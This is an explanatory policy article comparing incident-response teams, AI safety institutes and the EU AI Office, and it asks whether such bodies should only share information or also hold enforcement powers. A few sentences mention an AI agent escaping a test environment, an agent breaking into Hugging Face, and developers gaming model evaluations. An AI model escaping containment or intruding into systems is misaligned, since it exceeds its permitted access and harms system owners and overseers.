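# Should cyber incident-response teams and AI safety bodies enforce rules or share information?

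## What incident-response and AI safety bodies do, and which powers they can hold

A computer security incident response team, or CSIRT, receives reports of cyber incidents, helps contain them and warns others. An incident is an event that harms a computer or AI system, or breaches its security or control. Most countries now have a national CSIRT, which the state designates to coordinate the country's response and deal with its counterparts abroad. Many of these teams call themselves CERTs, for computer emergency response team. Since 2023 several governments have also set up AI safety institutes, which test advanced AI models and study their risks.

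These bodies need information that private firms hold, and people disagree about what powers a body should have over a firm that shares it. Some national CSIRTs can only give advice. Others can order a firm to act, and some are part of a regulator, which has enforcement powers over a set of firms.

### One incident, step by step

Suppose a regional water company manages its network through an appliance with a flaw that nobody has reported yet. One night an attacker gets in through the flaw, copies an administrator's password and starts looking for a way to reach the pumps.

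Detection happens inside the company. Monitoring software flags a 3 a.m. login from an unfamiliar address, and an analyst decides whether it is a false alarm. The analyst also groups related alerts, so that five alarms about one machine become one case. FIRST, the international association of response teams, lists both tasks in its *Computer Security Incident Response Team (CSIRT) Services Framework* (2019). *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025) adopts the threshold in US federal law, under which an event becomes an incident once it actually or imminently jeopardises the confidentiality, integrity or availability of information or a system, or breaks security rules. If a firewall had happened to block the attacker, the company would have had a near miss, an event that could have become an incident but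 did not.

The company then reports to the national CSIRT. Accepting reports is a CSIRT's most important task, according to CIRCL's *first csirt services framework*, a copy of the FIRST catalogue. Reports come in many formats from victims, other teams and automated systems. Skierka, Morgus and colleagues (2015), in *CSIRT Basics for Policy-Makers*, put the load at thousands or even hundreds of thousands of requests a day. The CSIRT then triages the reports, which means sorting them and deciding which to handle first, with top priority given to a case like an intruder close to a city's water pumps.

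The CSIRT's analysts now ask for system logs and any files the intruder left behind. In its handbook for response teams, Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute (CMU/SEI, 2003) compares this work to that of fire investigators sifting through ashes. In the invented case, an analyst notices that a hospital and a port operator have reported odd logins through the same appliance within the past week. None of the three victims could have seen that pattern alone, and a central team can see it only if all three have reported.

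Containment comes next, and the CSIRT's role in it varies. It may send people to the site, help remotely or only coordinate the others involved. It advises the water company to disconnect the appliance from the pumps, but the company's leadership normally decides on a step that drastic. *National CSIRTs and Their Role in Computer Security Incident Response* (Morgus, Skierka and colleagues, 2015) describes a conflict between the response team, which wants the system repaired, and police investigators, who may want to leave it compromised a little longer to gather evidence against the culprit.

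Last, the CSIRT alerts the appliance's manufacturer, which writes a patch, and sends other users a bulletin describing the flaw and the signs of an attack. The bulletin will usually leave out the water company's name, since most CSIRTs shield those who report incidents from public disclosure. The CMU/SEI handbook explains that nobody will report to a team that cannot handle information properly, and that without reports the team is "almost useless". Meanwhile, the water company is still rebuilding. Nelson and colleagues write that recovery used to take a day or two but now often takes weeks or months.

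Organisations also exchange reports and warnings through information-sharing centres. An industry's centre is often called an ISAC, for information sharing and analysis center. A water-sector ISAC would pass the bulletin to other water companies, along with whatever its members had seen on their own networks. Sharing centres generally organise a response across their sector and leave technical repairs to others.

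Responding to incidents makes up only about 20% of a national incident-response team's work, according to *Getting started with a national CSIRT* (Duijnhoven, Poppink et al., 2021). The rest is prevention, detection, information sharing, outreach and applying past lessons. The figure is a practitioners' rule of thumb, but it matters when arguing about a team's powers, because the team may need a firm's cooperation long before the firm has an incident to report.

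### From the Morris worm to national teams

On 2 November 1988 a 23-year-old student, Robert Tappan Morris, released a self-copying program that did far more damage than he had intended. CMU/SEI (2003) estimated that the worm infected about a tenth of the 60,000 to 80,000 machines then on the Internet, many of them mail servers. Six days after its release, the US defence research agency, DARPA, held a meeting to work out what had gone wrong. Staff at several universities had the skill to analyse the worm while it was still spreading, but they had worked separately and repeated one another's efforts. With mail down and many sites disconnected, they had no quick way to send out the remedy, and machines that administrators had already cleaned caught the worm again.

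DARPA concluded that coordination was missing and paid the Software Engineering Institute to provide it. The CERT Coordination Center opened at Carnegie Mellon in December 1988 with four technical staff and a manager. Its founders did not intend it to be the only such team, and within about a year the US Department of Energy, NASA and the military had their own.

A second worm, called WANK, spread in October 1989. Three teams worked on it together and sent out warnings. Many administrators ignored the warnings, and a variant infected their machines two weeks later. The early teams could do little about this because, as Skierka and colleagues note, they could only issue alerts and recommendations.

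In November 1990, ten American teams and one French team founded what became FIRST, the Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams. It is a voluntary network that relies on personal trust. As of 2015, two existing members had to nominate a new team, which then needed a site visit and a two-thirds vote of the steering committee to join. FIRST has since grown to more than 820 teams in over 110 countries, as SecurityBrief US reported in *FIRST marks record growth in global cyber defence* (2026).

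Governments came to the field later. In many countries the first CSIRT started in a university or a research network, and some of those teams served as the national contact without any official mandate. Brazil created a national team in 1997, and the United States formed US-CERT inside its Department of Homeland Security in 2003. Duijnhoven and colleagues date wider government involvement to around 2005, when governments began to see that protecting their own networks was not enough. Large attacks on Estonia in 2007 and Georgia in 2008 reinforced that view. By 2015 the CERT Coordination Center listed national teams in 89 countries, and the International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency, listed them in 102. Carnegie Mellon still convenes the national teams every year, and Montenegro's Cybersecurity Agency (2026) attended the 21st meeting in Denver.

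### How much a team can make others do

A CSIRT's constituency is the people and organisations it serves. The CMU/SEI handbook sorts teams by their authority over their constituency. It illustrates each level of authority with the same example, in which a widely used network program has a dangerous flaw and a patch is available.

A team with full authority can require everyone it serves to disconnect from the network until they have installed a patch, and can itself disconnect those who refuse. A team with shared authority takes part in the decision and can press people to disconnect and help them do it, but cannot order them to. A team with no authority can share information, advise and try to persuade. The handbook adds a rarer kind, indirect authority, in which a team can put pressure on the people it serves through another relationship, as an Internet provider can with its customers.

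Authority also affects which services a team can offer. A team without authority may be unable to trace an intruder or watch for break-ins on other people's networks unless the owners agree to it by contract. According to the handbook, even a team with total control has to earn trust, and a new team needs about a year before it has a stable group of people who report to it.

These levels describe control over machines during an emergency. They suit a team inside a company or a university, where the employer grants the authority. They do not cover the power to punish. A university team with full authority can disconnect a physics department's machines but cannot fine the department. A regulator that fines a water company a year after an attack may have had no means of disconnecting anything while the attack was happening.

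### The powers a state can add

The state can also give a national body legal powers over private firms. The table lists these powers from mildest to most severe, as they would apply to the water company.

| Power | What the body could do |
|---|---|
| Receive voluntary reports | Take the call, if the company chooses to make one |
| Receive compulsory reports | Expect a report by a deadline, because the law obliges the company to send it |
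| Compel further information | Demand the logs, and the emails in which managers discussed the appliance |
| Inspect | Send staff to examine the network and the security records |
| Order a fix | Require the company to disconnect or replace the appliance |
| Fine or prosecute | Penalise the company, or bring a case against it in court |

The last four rows are enforcement powers, meaning legal authority to compel information, inspect, issue binding orders or impose penalties. In EU cyber law, a body with such powers is a competent authority. The second row is easy to misread, because a duty to report binds the company, but the body receiving the report may only offer help and have no power over anyone.

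States do not have to grant the powers in this order, or grant all of them to the same body. Morgus and colleagues found in 2015 that Finland's national centre could order telecommunications providers to take corrective action during an incident. Hungary's team described its role in legal proceedings only as helping to start them. GFCE's *National Computer Security Incident Response Teams (CSIRTs)*, a set of good practices from an international forum on building cyber capacity, describes levels of authority from advice to enforcement. It does not recommend a particular level, but it does recommend that governments choose one in advance, so that they do not have to argue during an emergency about who may give orders.

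A state can fine a water company for failing to report a cyber incident or for having poor security. The first kind of fine gives the company a reason to report. But if the report can then be used as evidence in a case about poor security, the company also has a reason to say as little as the law allows.

### Where the bodies sit

A firm can often learn more about a team from its host organisation than from its formal mandate. Most national CSIRTs are part of government, commonly within or under a ministry. Lithuania's centre comes under the Ministry of National Defence. Jakštas, in *Booklets on National Cybersecurity Institutions*, says it both coordinates incident response and checks that organisations meet security requirements.

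Britain placed its National Cyber Security Centre, which opened in 2016, inside the signals intelligence agency GCHQ. The centre absorbed the earlier national incident-response team and GCHQ's own information-assurance arm. A year earlier, Morgus and colleagues had argued against this kind of placement, drawing on interviews with 67 practitioners and experts, mostly in the United States and Europe. They warned that firms might withhold information for fear of incriminating themselves, and that foreign teams might share less with a body they saw as part of an intelligence service. The interviews are good evidence of what practitioners feared, but they do not measure how much reporting any country lost.

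Tanzania placed its team inside a regulator, the Tanzania Communications Regulatory Authority. Other teams sit outside government. AusCERT, which acted as Australia's national team before the government created its own, is based at the University of Queensland and funded by membership fees. Japan's JPCERT/CC is a non-governmental organisation, although most of its money comes from the state. Being outside government does not guarantee a reputation for independence. In November 2015, press reports suggested that the CERT Coordination Center, which is based at a university, had helped the FBI unmask users of the anonymous browsing system Tor, and some observers thought it might lose its standing as an honest broker.

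An industry association or a group of operators can also run its own body, such as the Financial Services ISAC in the United States. Such a body may have only loose ties to the national CSIRT, and any power it has over its members comes from the terms on which they joined.

One agency can also perform two of these functions. Jakštas recommends a model in which a regulatory unit receives compulsory reports, a CERT in the same agency handles voluntary information sharing, and internal policies control what passes between them. How much this reassures a company's lawyers depends on whether those policies bind the agency and how easily a later director could change them.

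### AI safety institutes and the dispute over powers

An AI safety institute is a government technical body that tests advanced AI models and studies their risks, usually without regulatory powers. The United Kingdom and the United States announced the first two in November 2023. Institute staff test models for dangerous abilities and weak safeguards, often before release, whereas a CSIRT begins a case when there is a sign that something has gone wrong. A typical institute has no legal right to see a model, so it tests what frontier AI developers (companies that train the most capable general-purpose models) agree to show it. This voluntary access corresponds to the top row of the table. As AI systems begin to cause incidents, governments have to decide whether an institute should receive the reports and whether it should have any power over the companies that send them.

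Arguments about both cyber and AI bodies tend to merge three questions:

1. Must the firm report?
2. Who receives the report?
3. Who may punish the firm, and for what?

Whether reporting is mandatory is a separate question from who receives the reports and whether that body can impose penalties. A legislature can require firms to report incidents to a body that cannot fine anyone, and a firm can voluntarily report an incident to a regulator. A call for mandatory reporting of AI incidents therefore leaves open whether firms should be penalized for the failures that the reports reveal.

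There are three main positions. Some people want a body that only collects and shares information, because they think firms will tell more to a body they have no reason to fear. Others want the body that receives reports to be able to investigate and punish too, because they argue that a firm can ignore advice and choose what to reveal. A third group wants separate bodies for the two jobs, linked by law, with a use restriction on the information passed between them. A use restriction limits what the authorities may do with a reported fact, for instance by barring it as evidence in a penalty case against the firm that reported it.

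## The case for a body that shares information and cannot punish

People who favour a body with no power to punish start from the fact that a national CSIRT relies on companies to report incidents. Morgus and colleagues point out that it does not monitor private companies' networks, and that the law often would not let it. If someone steals a password from a water company, for example, the team does not know until someone at the company tells it.

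The call is most useful in the first hours, when a warning might still reach other users of the appliance before the attacker does. At that point the company's staff know very little, and some of what they know is embarrassing. Perhaps a manager put off replacing the appliance to save money. Other users most need to learn how the attacker got in, but a regulator could use the same fact to show that the company was careless.

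On this view, a company that has had a cyber incident will report sooner and more fully to a CSIRT that can only help than to one that can also fine it. The company risks little by telling a CSIRT without that power everything, and it gets free expertise in return. If the CSIRT can impose fines, the company will consult its lawyers before reporting, and they will want to wait until the facts are settled and then disclose only what the law requires. The company could meet its legal deadline that way and still report too late and too vaguely to help anyone else.

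The same reasoning applies across borders. An attack may pass through servers in several countries, and no CSIRT can order a foreign one to help. Teams cooperate out of trust, and a team that suspects its counterpart of passing the data to police or spies will share less.

Most of this reasoning would still hold if the law required companies to report. But the argument only works if the body can keep reports confidential, as well as being unable to fine. If a CSIRT cannot fine a company but forwards every report to a regulator, the company's lawyers have just as much to worry about.

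### What response teams feared in 2015

Much of this case appears in a 2015 study of national CSIRTs by Morgus and colleagues, which the think tanks Global Public Policy Institute (GPPi) and New America published jointly. They wrote it when technical staff increasingly worried that governments were politicising incident response. They quote a working group of the Internet Governance Forum, a UN-convened meeting on internet policy, which had looked at new national centres that report to security or police bodies. The group warned that such reporting lines "can in some cases seriously hamper cooperation with other CSIRTs", though it did not think they were always wrong.

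A CSIRT inside a police force belongs to an organization that wants a culprit, and a company's report might show that the company itself was negligent. An intelligence agency may want a software flaw to stay open so that it can use it in its own operations. Michael Daniel, then the US cybersecurity coordinator, acknowledged in 2014 that disclosing a flaw can mean giving up a chance to collect crucial intelligence. A company that reports a flaw to a CSIRT inside such an agency therefore cannot be sure that the flaw will be patched.

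Teams in different countries may not agree on what counts as a threat. A Russian strategy document listed interference in the state's internal affairs and violations of public order as threats. A foreign team that sends data to Russia's government CSIRT therefore has to consider whether the data could help get someone arrested for what they published. One practitioner told researchers that Western teams complain about requests to take down websites when the motive is clearly censorship. Once one team starts withholding information, the other is likely to do the same.

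The study compares three arrangements between a CSIRT and the police and intelligence agencies: informal relations, an official liaison with written rules, or complete separation. Morgus and colleagues would ideally choose separation. They still wanted a formal channel to the police, because CSIRTs rely on the police to go after attackers, and they recommended removing identifying details from whatever passes through it. They also recognized that a separated team loses intelligence that could help it warn people, and that others may not believe it is independent, since many governments already claim that their teams are.

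Some cases in the study do not fit the trust argument well. In 2011 attackers broke into DigiNotar, a Dutch company that issued the digital certificates browsers use to check a website's identity. DigiNotar intended to hide the break-in from the public and the authorities. Google and Mozilla discovered it more than a month later, following a report from a Gmail user in Iran, and the Dutch CSIRT heard about it from its German counterpart. Morgus and colleagues list reputation as well as liability among the reasons companies keep quiet. A company whose business depends on being trusted has a reason to hide a break-in, whatever powers the CSIRT has.

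Companies sometimes do go to the police and intelligence agencies. In American finance, the sector's ISAC had a partnership with the FBI, which was often among the first public bodies to hear of an attack. Other companies went to an intelligence agency first, because it could overlook a minor offence that the police would have to investigate. These examples suggest that companies care less about the kind of agency than about what it will do with the particular facts they hand over. This fits a narrower version of the argument, that firms hold back when they expect a report to be used against them.

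The study is mainly about police and intelligence agencies and covers little about regulators' fines, so citing it against fining powers extends its reasoning. Morgus and colleagues also acknowledged a "significant lack of empirical data" on the trade-offs they described, and proposed a regular survey of CSIRTs to collect it.

### How extra powers can reduce sharing

Jisc, which runs the network connecting Britain's universities, reached a similar conclusion through legal reasoning. In a blog post from when the EU's general data protection law was still a draft, Jisc considered what happens when a government CERT gains powers that other CERTs lack.

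Suppose a university's response team collects records of network traffic to protect the university. Data protection law ties the use of personal data to the purpose it was collected for. A government CERT that works under a special statute, as Denmark's did, or that also investigates crimes has different purposes, so the law may stop the university team from handing over the records. Even where the law allows it, the team has told students and staff how it will use their data, and the government CERT may not be bound by the same promises. Jisc feared that teams would share only what the law required. New powers could, "paradoxically", leave the government CERT with less information from its peers.

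The post also describes how one body with strong powers, Britain's National High-Tech Crime Unit, tried to reassure companies. The police unit expected businesses to withhold information that might end up as evidence in court, where it would probably become public. It therefore adopted a confidentiality charter, promising to use what businesses told it only as intelligence and not to disclose it or present it in court without the source's consent.

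The charter shows that police officers themselves took the fear seriously. It also weakens the claim that a body must have no powers, because the unit kept its powers and promised to limit their use. Jisc gives no figures on whether businesses shared more as a result.

### The British and American AI institutes

Britain's AI Security Institute, formerly the AI Safety Institute, is a research body inside government. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) reports that its tests of unreleased models have found dozens of vulnerabilities. The institute's testing software, Inspect, is free for anyone to use, and several other countries' institutes have adopted it.

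Like a typical institute, it has no legal power to make a company share a model. The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, in *Guardrails for growth* (2026), says it "is not a regulator". Britain also has no law on the safety of frontier AI. The committee's list of gaps includes statutory access to models, compulsory incident reporting and a power to restrict or halt a model's deployment.

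The government has not committed to filling them. Narayan (2026), the minister for AI, told the committee's chair in September that the government was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration". In October the Cabinet Office, in *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026), said ministers would consider how to identify and report serious AI incidents and near misses through the regime of the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. That could make some reporting compulsory. The announcement did not settle who would receive the reports, or whether a company could face a penalty for what it reported.

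The American body began as the US AI Safety Institute and later became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. In September 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to replace "AI" with "superintelligence", as Giella reported in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (2026). The centre is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. It is part of the Commerce Department and is responsible for assessing the safety of new AI systems.

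CAISSI, too, grew out of voluntary arrangements. Under President Biden, leading companies agreed to share details of their models with it and to follow the administration's testing guidelines. In June 2026 a House committee advanced a bill by Representative Jay Obernolte to put the centre into law and authorise its funding (Roll Call, *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science*, 2026). Until Congress passes such a law, the centre depends on the executive branch for its existence and has no powers of its own over private companies.

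*Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press account carried by ABC News, describes how the administration hired a director for the centre in April and dismissed him within days. His successor resigned after a few months. The centre stopped publishing its reports on how safely AI systems performed, and in August members of Congress began asking why.

Two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had recently asked the centre's officials to report to it informally. A month earlier, Reuters had relayed a report by The Information that the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House (*US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*, 2026). Critics worry that the White House could alter or mute the centre's findings to please the technology industry. Others think being closer to the president could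 bring the centre more prominence and money.

For the trust argument, this is a version of the 2015 worry about placement. A company might be happy to show a model's weaknesses to a few government scientists but much less happy to show a president's staff, even if the body involved had no power to fine it.

### Access and staff

Supporters of the voluntary model think it gets these institutes early access to models and candid information from companies, both of which a regulator would struggle to obtain. A company that hands over an unreleased model exposes a valuable secret and risks an unflattering result weeks before a launch. It has less to fear from testers who cannot stop the launch, and they tell it about weaknesses while it can still fix them. With a regulator, the company would have reason to prepare for the visit, supply only what the law requires and keep its doubts to itself.

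A body that cannot punish may also find it easier to recruit staff. Testing a frontier model takes people whom the AI companies also want to hire. Cavanaugh and Camilleri write that the British institute has brought top technical talent into government even though it pays less than the private sector. Supporters can credit the work, since researchers get to study the newest models before almost anyone else, while inspectors spend their time on compliance.

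The Commons committee partly agrees. It wants new statutory powers, but it also says that voluntary cooperation and access to talent make the institute's work possible, and it asks the government to protect both.

It is harder to show that the lack of powers produced these results. The British and American bodies both lack such powers but have fared very differently. CAISI, the American body, receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British institute's budget according to the Associated Press, and has lost staff and two directors. Money and steady political support may explain more of the British institute's success than its lack of powers does. The comparison cannot settle the question because nobody has run a well-funded institute with powers to compel alongside one without them.

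### Proposals for an AI sharing centre

Testing models before release doesn't settle how developers and their customers should learn from each other when something goes wrong. If one developer's agent escaped from a test environment through a badly configured network connection, every other developer would want to check its own connections that day. An information sharing and analysis center (ISAC) circulates security warnings among banks or water companies, and several proposals would create something similar for AI.

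The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for an AI-ISAC, led by the Department of Homeland Security, to spread warnings about AI-related threats among operators of critical infrastructure. The centre would mainly serve organisations like the water company, which may use AI or face attackers who do.

Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) make a broader proposal in *AI Security Priorities*, an agenda written mainly by researchers at the security company Irregular and the research institute RAND. It calls for dedicated, trusted systems through which AI companies, other industries and government can exchange threat intelligence, incident reports and security lessons. It also recommends that the government share classified threat intelligence with the AI companies, so that information flows both ways.

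The agenda ranked information and incident sharing sixth for cost-effectiveness and second for importance, behind a national strategy to deter other states from stealing or sabotaging AI assets. The researchers interviewed senior experts to help identify possible priorities. Then 14 people from industry, government and civil society refined and scored the most promising ones at a workshop. The importance score is the average of their ratings. Seven more experts judged how difficult each priority would be to carry out. The cost-effectiveness score weighs importance against the effort needed and how much others are already doing.

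Information sharing's lower rank for cost-effectiveness suggests that the experts thought it was harder to set up than some rival projects, or less neglected. Writing playbooks for responding to AI incidents, a more modest project, ranked third for cost-effectiveness but was not in the top ten for importance.

Only 14 experts did the scoring, so inviting a few different people could have changed the ranking. Some of the agenda's contributors also work for companies that sell AI security services. Their disclosure statement lists several recommendations that could bring those companies business, including ones on red-teaming (testing a system by attacking it) and auditing. It does not list information sharing, so this conflict of interest matters less here than elsewhere in the agenda. The ranking supports building channels for sharing information, but the experts were not asked to choose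 between a body that can fine companies and one that cannot.

In 2023 Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, home of the CERT Coordination Center, set up an AI Security Incident Response Team. The team applies the centre's method to AI systems. It takes reports of flaws and attacks, and works with the affected developers on a remedy. Like the early CERTs, it cannot order developers to act, so it has to persuade them.

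### Depending on the companies it tests

The main objection to all these bodies is that they cannot compel the companies they depend on to act. The Commons committee warns that a company that cooperates only by choice can still withhold an unreleased model, keep an incident to itself, or do nothing when the government disagrees with it about a model's safety.

The British institute lost access to new AI models in September 2026. The White House had asked the leading AI companies to withhold them until US agencies had finished their own reviews, according to press reports that Cavanaugh and Camilleri cite. No British law obliged the companies to provide the models, so the institute had no legal claim to them. It regained access after 17 days. On 12 October the Cabinet Office announced that the institute was testing the latest models, "following work with leading AI developers and the US Government".

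A disagreement over safety would be harder to handle. Suppose the institute concludes that a new model would significantly help someone planning a biological attack, and the developer disagrees and prepares to release it. The institute can argue in private or publish its findings, but if it publishes, the developer may be slower to share its next model. The institute therefore always has a reason to soften its reports, and outsiders would find it hard to tell whether it had. A body that stops publishing, as the American centre has, gives up its main form of pressure.

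Supporters reply in part that legal powers would achieve less than critics expect. The committee itself notes that most of the leading models come from companies based in the United States and China, outside Britain's jurisdiction. Parliament could attach conditions to selling a model in Britain, but a company might then launch it there later. This argument is much stronger for Britain than for the United States, where many of these companies have their headquarters.

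Cavanaugh and Camilleri suggest making the institute less dependent on any single favour. They want it to help British testing firms grow, set requirements for testing AI used in critical infrastructure, and study ways to verify developers' claims and trace what AI agents do. They think it could also act as an honest broker between countries, because Britain is not one of the two AI superpowers. These roles would give the institute more to offer and make losing access to a model less damaging, but they would not help when a developer refuses to fix a dangerous fault.

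Supporters can answer that pressing companies is someone else's job. The committee wants the government, which answers to Parliament, to decide how much risk is acceptable. The institute could supply the technical findings and leave ministers or a regulator to act on them. But before handing over their next model, developers would want to know which findings reach the minister and what the minister may do with them.

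## The case for giving the body enforcement powers

People who want the body to have enforcement powers agree that it depends on companies for information, but they see that dependence as the problem. A company that can choose what to report will report what suits it, and the body will have no way to learn the rest.

Suppose the water company truthfully tells the national CSIRT that an attacker got in through a flaw nobody had reported, but leaves out that its software had flagged strange logins for two weeks before anyone opened an alert. An advisory team can ask for the logs, and the company can reply that its lawyers are still reviewing them. The team will then publish a bulletin advising other water companies to patch the appliance, although many of them may have the same backlog of unread alerts. A team that could require the company to hand over its logs could check its account. Knowing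 this, the company would have less reason to leave things out of its first report.

Reading those logs and probing an AI model for dangerous abilities both take skill, and supporters of a single body doubt that a state can recruit enough experts for two bodies. If an institute did the testing and a separate regulator imposed the penalties, the regulator would need its own experts to defend a finding against the company's experts, or would have to accept the institute's findings without checking them.

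Supporters also want a body that can act on what it finds. Ritchie, in *Burnham should regulate AI at the model level*, urges a Labour government under Andy Burnham to create a regulator for the most powerful models. Ritchie compares Britain's AI Security Institute to a fire alarm in a building that still needs sprinklers and fire exits, because it can warn of a risk but cannot act on it. Ritchie also expects companies to become less cooperative. They now get useful testing for free, but once the institute has warned a company about a danger, someone harmed by the model could cite the warning in a negligence claim, so the company might prefer not to be warned.

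These arguments support different powers. Selective reporting is a reason to let the body demand documents, carry out inspections and penalize companies that refuse. Justifying a fine for the water company's unread alerts also requires arguing that companies won't fix their faults unless those faults cost them money. The shortage of experts is a reason to give both jobs to one body, whatever its powers.

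In October, Britain's AI minister drew a comparison with Parliament's laws to protect children in mills, which had achieved little because the state could not enforce them (Narayan, 2026, *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*). In 1833 the state created a factory inspectorate, with four inspectors for thousands of mills. Britain's position on AI is roughly the reverse, since the institute has more than a hundred technical experts but no frontier AI law to enforce.

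### What the British proposals ask for

The Ada Lovelace Institute, an independent research body on data and AI, called for statutory powers six months after the government institute opened. Its case in *Safety first?* (2024) drew on conversations with dozens of people in industry, civil society and universities. Four large companies had promised the government institute access to new models before release. According to press reports the Ada Lovelace Institute cited, three of the four had not provided it for their latest models.

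Even with access, testers could usually only send prompts to a model and read its answers. They could not examine the training data. A developer could also alter the model after the test, so the results might not describe the version the public used. Many evaluators whom the Ada Lovelace Institute interviewed thought testing practice suited companies better than the public, since companies care most about performance and failures that would embarrass them.

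The Ada Lovelace Institute asked Parliament to let the AI safety institute and other regulators compel companies to provide models, training data and documentation. It also wanted them to have the power to block the release of models or products that appeared too unsafe, and to remove unsafe products from sale. It compared this to the regulation of medicines, where a company must satisfy a regulator before it can sell a drug. It noted that established safety regulators typically cost more than £100 million a year to run, and suggested that fees or levies on the industry might pay for this one.

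The same article describes a weakness in the medicines comparison. A regulator can test whether a drug works for its intended use, but tests of a general-purpose model reveal little about the safety of the products that other companies build on it, and developers can game the tests. A power to block releases would therefore rest on evidence that the Ada Lovelace Institute itself considered inadequate. It proposed that the government institute work with sector regulators, such as those for health, and test products where people use them.

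It has since repeated the call in a different form. In August 2025 it set five tests for a British AI bill, including one on regulators' powers to intervene, according to MLex's *UK AI bill must address who defines AI safety, think tank says* (2025). In July 2026 it called for a dedicated regulator that could compel access to models, set conditions for their release and intervene when it found harm. MLex's *UK AI model testing leaves regulatory enforcement gap, says top research group* (2026) summarises the think tank's complaint that the government institute had excellent technical staff but no connection to regulatory action. A regulator could supply that connection either by absorbing the institute or by acting on its findings, so the newer proposal is less clearly an argument for a single body.

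ControlAI, a campaign group that warns of human extinction from advanced AI, wants the institute itself to become the regulator. Its undated proposal, *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems*, would require three kinds of licence:

- A developer would need a training licence before using more than 10^25 calculations to train a model. It would have to present plans for reducing risks and for shutting down a dangerous system.
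- A data centre capable of more than 10^17 calculations per second would need a compute licence. It would have to track its hardware and verify who its customers were. At that speed, a centre would take about three years to perform 10^25 calculations.
- A company building an application on a licensed model would need an application licence, which it would get automatically unless it significantly increased the model's abilities.

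The regulator would also ban some systems outright, including any that surpassed human intelligence in general tasks and any that improved or developed other AI systems. A new AI Security Board could order companies to shut models down. Developers would need permission before they had done anything wrong, which goes far beyond punishing a company for a failure or for hiding one. The proposal supports a strong regulator but sets out no scheme for reporting incidents, so it doesn't show how the regulator would learn about failures.

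The Tony Blair Institute, a policy organisation founded by the former prime minister, took a more cautious view in *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* (2024), a joint paper with academics and others. It wanted Parliament to give the AI Safety Institute independence and a legal basis but not regulatory powers, because it thought the safety institute would then lose its position as a trusted technical body. The safety institute would monitor whether developers met their obligations and publish the results, and existing regulators would enforce those obligations.

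The paper accepts part of the argument for enforcement. It notes that companies in other sectors often ignore voluntary codes when nobody monitors or enforces them. It recommends including some penalties in the law, even though it expects fines to have limited effect and doubts that Britain could stop a model's release worldwide. A separate frontier AI regulator might eventually be needed. Until then, ministers could impose penalties based on the institute's evidence, with safeguards against political misuse.

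Contributors to the paper included a co-founder of Anthropic and policy staff from Microsoft and Meta, all companies that such a law might cover, although the paper says contributors did not necessarily endorse every point. Its case for waiting also relied on the judgement that frontier systems posed only limited risks to security at the time. Less than two years later, an agent running on OpenAI models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face.

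### How the EU AI Office works

The European Union's AI Office already has enforcement powers. It is part of the European Commission, the EU's executive, and is the only body that enforces the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models (European Parliamentary Research Service, 2026). It receives incident reports, evaluates models and investigates their developers, and the Commission can then fine them. In cyber security, India's national incident-response team, CERT-In, also has a legal power to demand information.

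Article 55 of the Act covers developers whose models pose "systemic risk". The Act presumes this risk in any model trained with more than 10^25 calculations, the threshold ControlAI also chose for its training licence. These developers must test their models, assess and reduce the risks, protect the models against theft and attack, and report serious incidents.

The Act requires a report without undue delay but sets no number of days. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary document that companies can follow to show they comply, sets the deadlines. A company has two days to report that its model was involved in a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, which includes the theft of a model. It has ten days for a death and fifteen for other serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment.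 Each period starts when the company learns that its model was involved. The company must send an update at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and a final report within 60 days of resolving it.

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI have signed the Code. Meta has not, but the Act still applies to it. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) notes that companies outside the Code can expect more requests for information and will have to answer in more detail.

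The office's powers get stronger in stages. Under Article 91 it can request technical documents, including descriptions of how a company trained and tested a model. If these are not enough, or if the independent experts on its Scientific Panel warn of a systemic risk, Article 92 lets it evaluate the model itself. It can appoint outside experts and demand access to the model, including its source code. Under Article 93 it can require a company to comply with the rules, reduce a risk or, at the extreme, restrict the model, withdraw it from the market or recall it. Before going that far, it can talk to the company and accept an offer to fix the problem, which the Commission can then make legally binding.

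Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier publicly mentioned a model recall in September, when a journalist asked about the incidents involving OpenAI's agents. Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, wrote that it was new for the Commission to raise a possible recall in connection with actual incidents.

Article 101 sets a maximum fine of 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Christoph calculates that 3% would exceed €9 billion for Alphabet, Google's parent company. Christoph gives a lower maximum, 1% or €7.5 million, for companies that refuse to provide information or access. But the official summary in the European Commission's *Article 101* applies the maximum of 3% or €15 million to failures to provide information as well.

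Developers of new models have had to follow these rules since 2 August 2025, but the office could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. For the year in between, it relied on what it calls technical compliance dialogues, in which companies explained their practices and officials suggested improvements. For models that were on the market before August 2025, developers generally have until August 2027 to comply.

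### From a request to a fine

The office sent its first formal requests, each titled "Simple request for information", on 24 August, three weeks after its powers began. According to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, developers of systemic-risk models received extra questions about their duties under Article 55. Mätzler's firm represents AI companies in their dealings with the office.

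In EU competition law, a company may leave a simple request for information unanswered, although the Commission can fine it for a misleading answer. If the Commission requests the information by formal decision, the company must answer or risk a fine. The AI Act narrows the difference between the two kinds of request, because Article 101 allows a fine for failing to supply requested information. On 3 August the law firm WSGR warned companies that ignoring a request could itself lead to enforcement.

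The Commission cannot impose a penalty through a request alone. It must first send the company its preliminary findings, let it respond in writing, and then adopt a binding decision. The detailed rules took effect on 10 August. They also cover the company's access to the case file, the protection of confidential information and time limits, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. The company can challenge a fine in the EU's Court of Justice.

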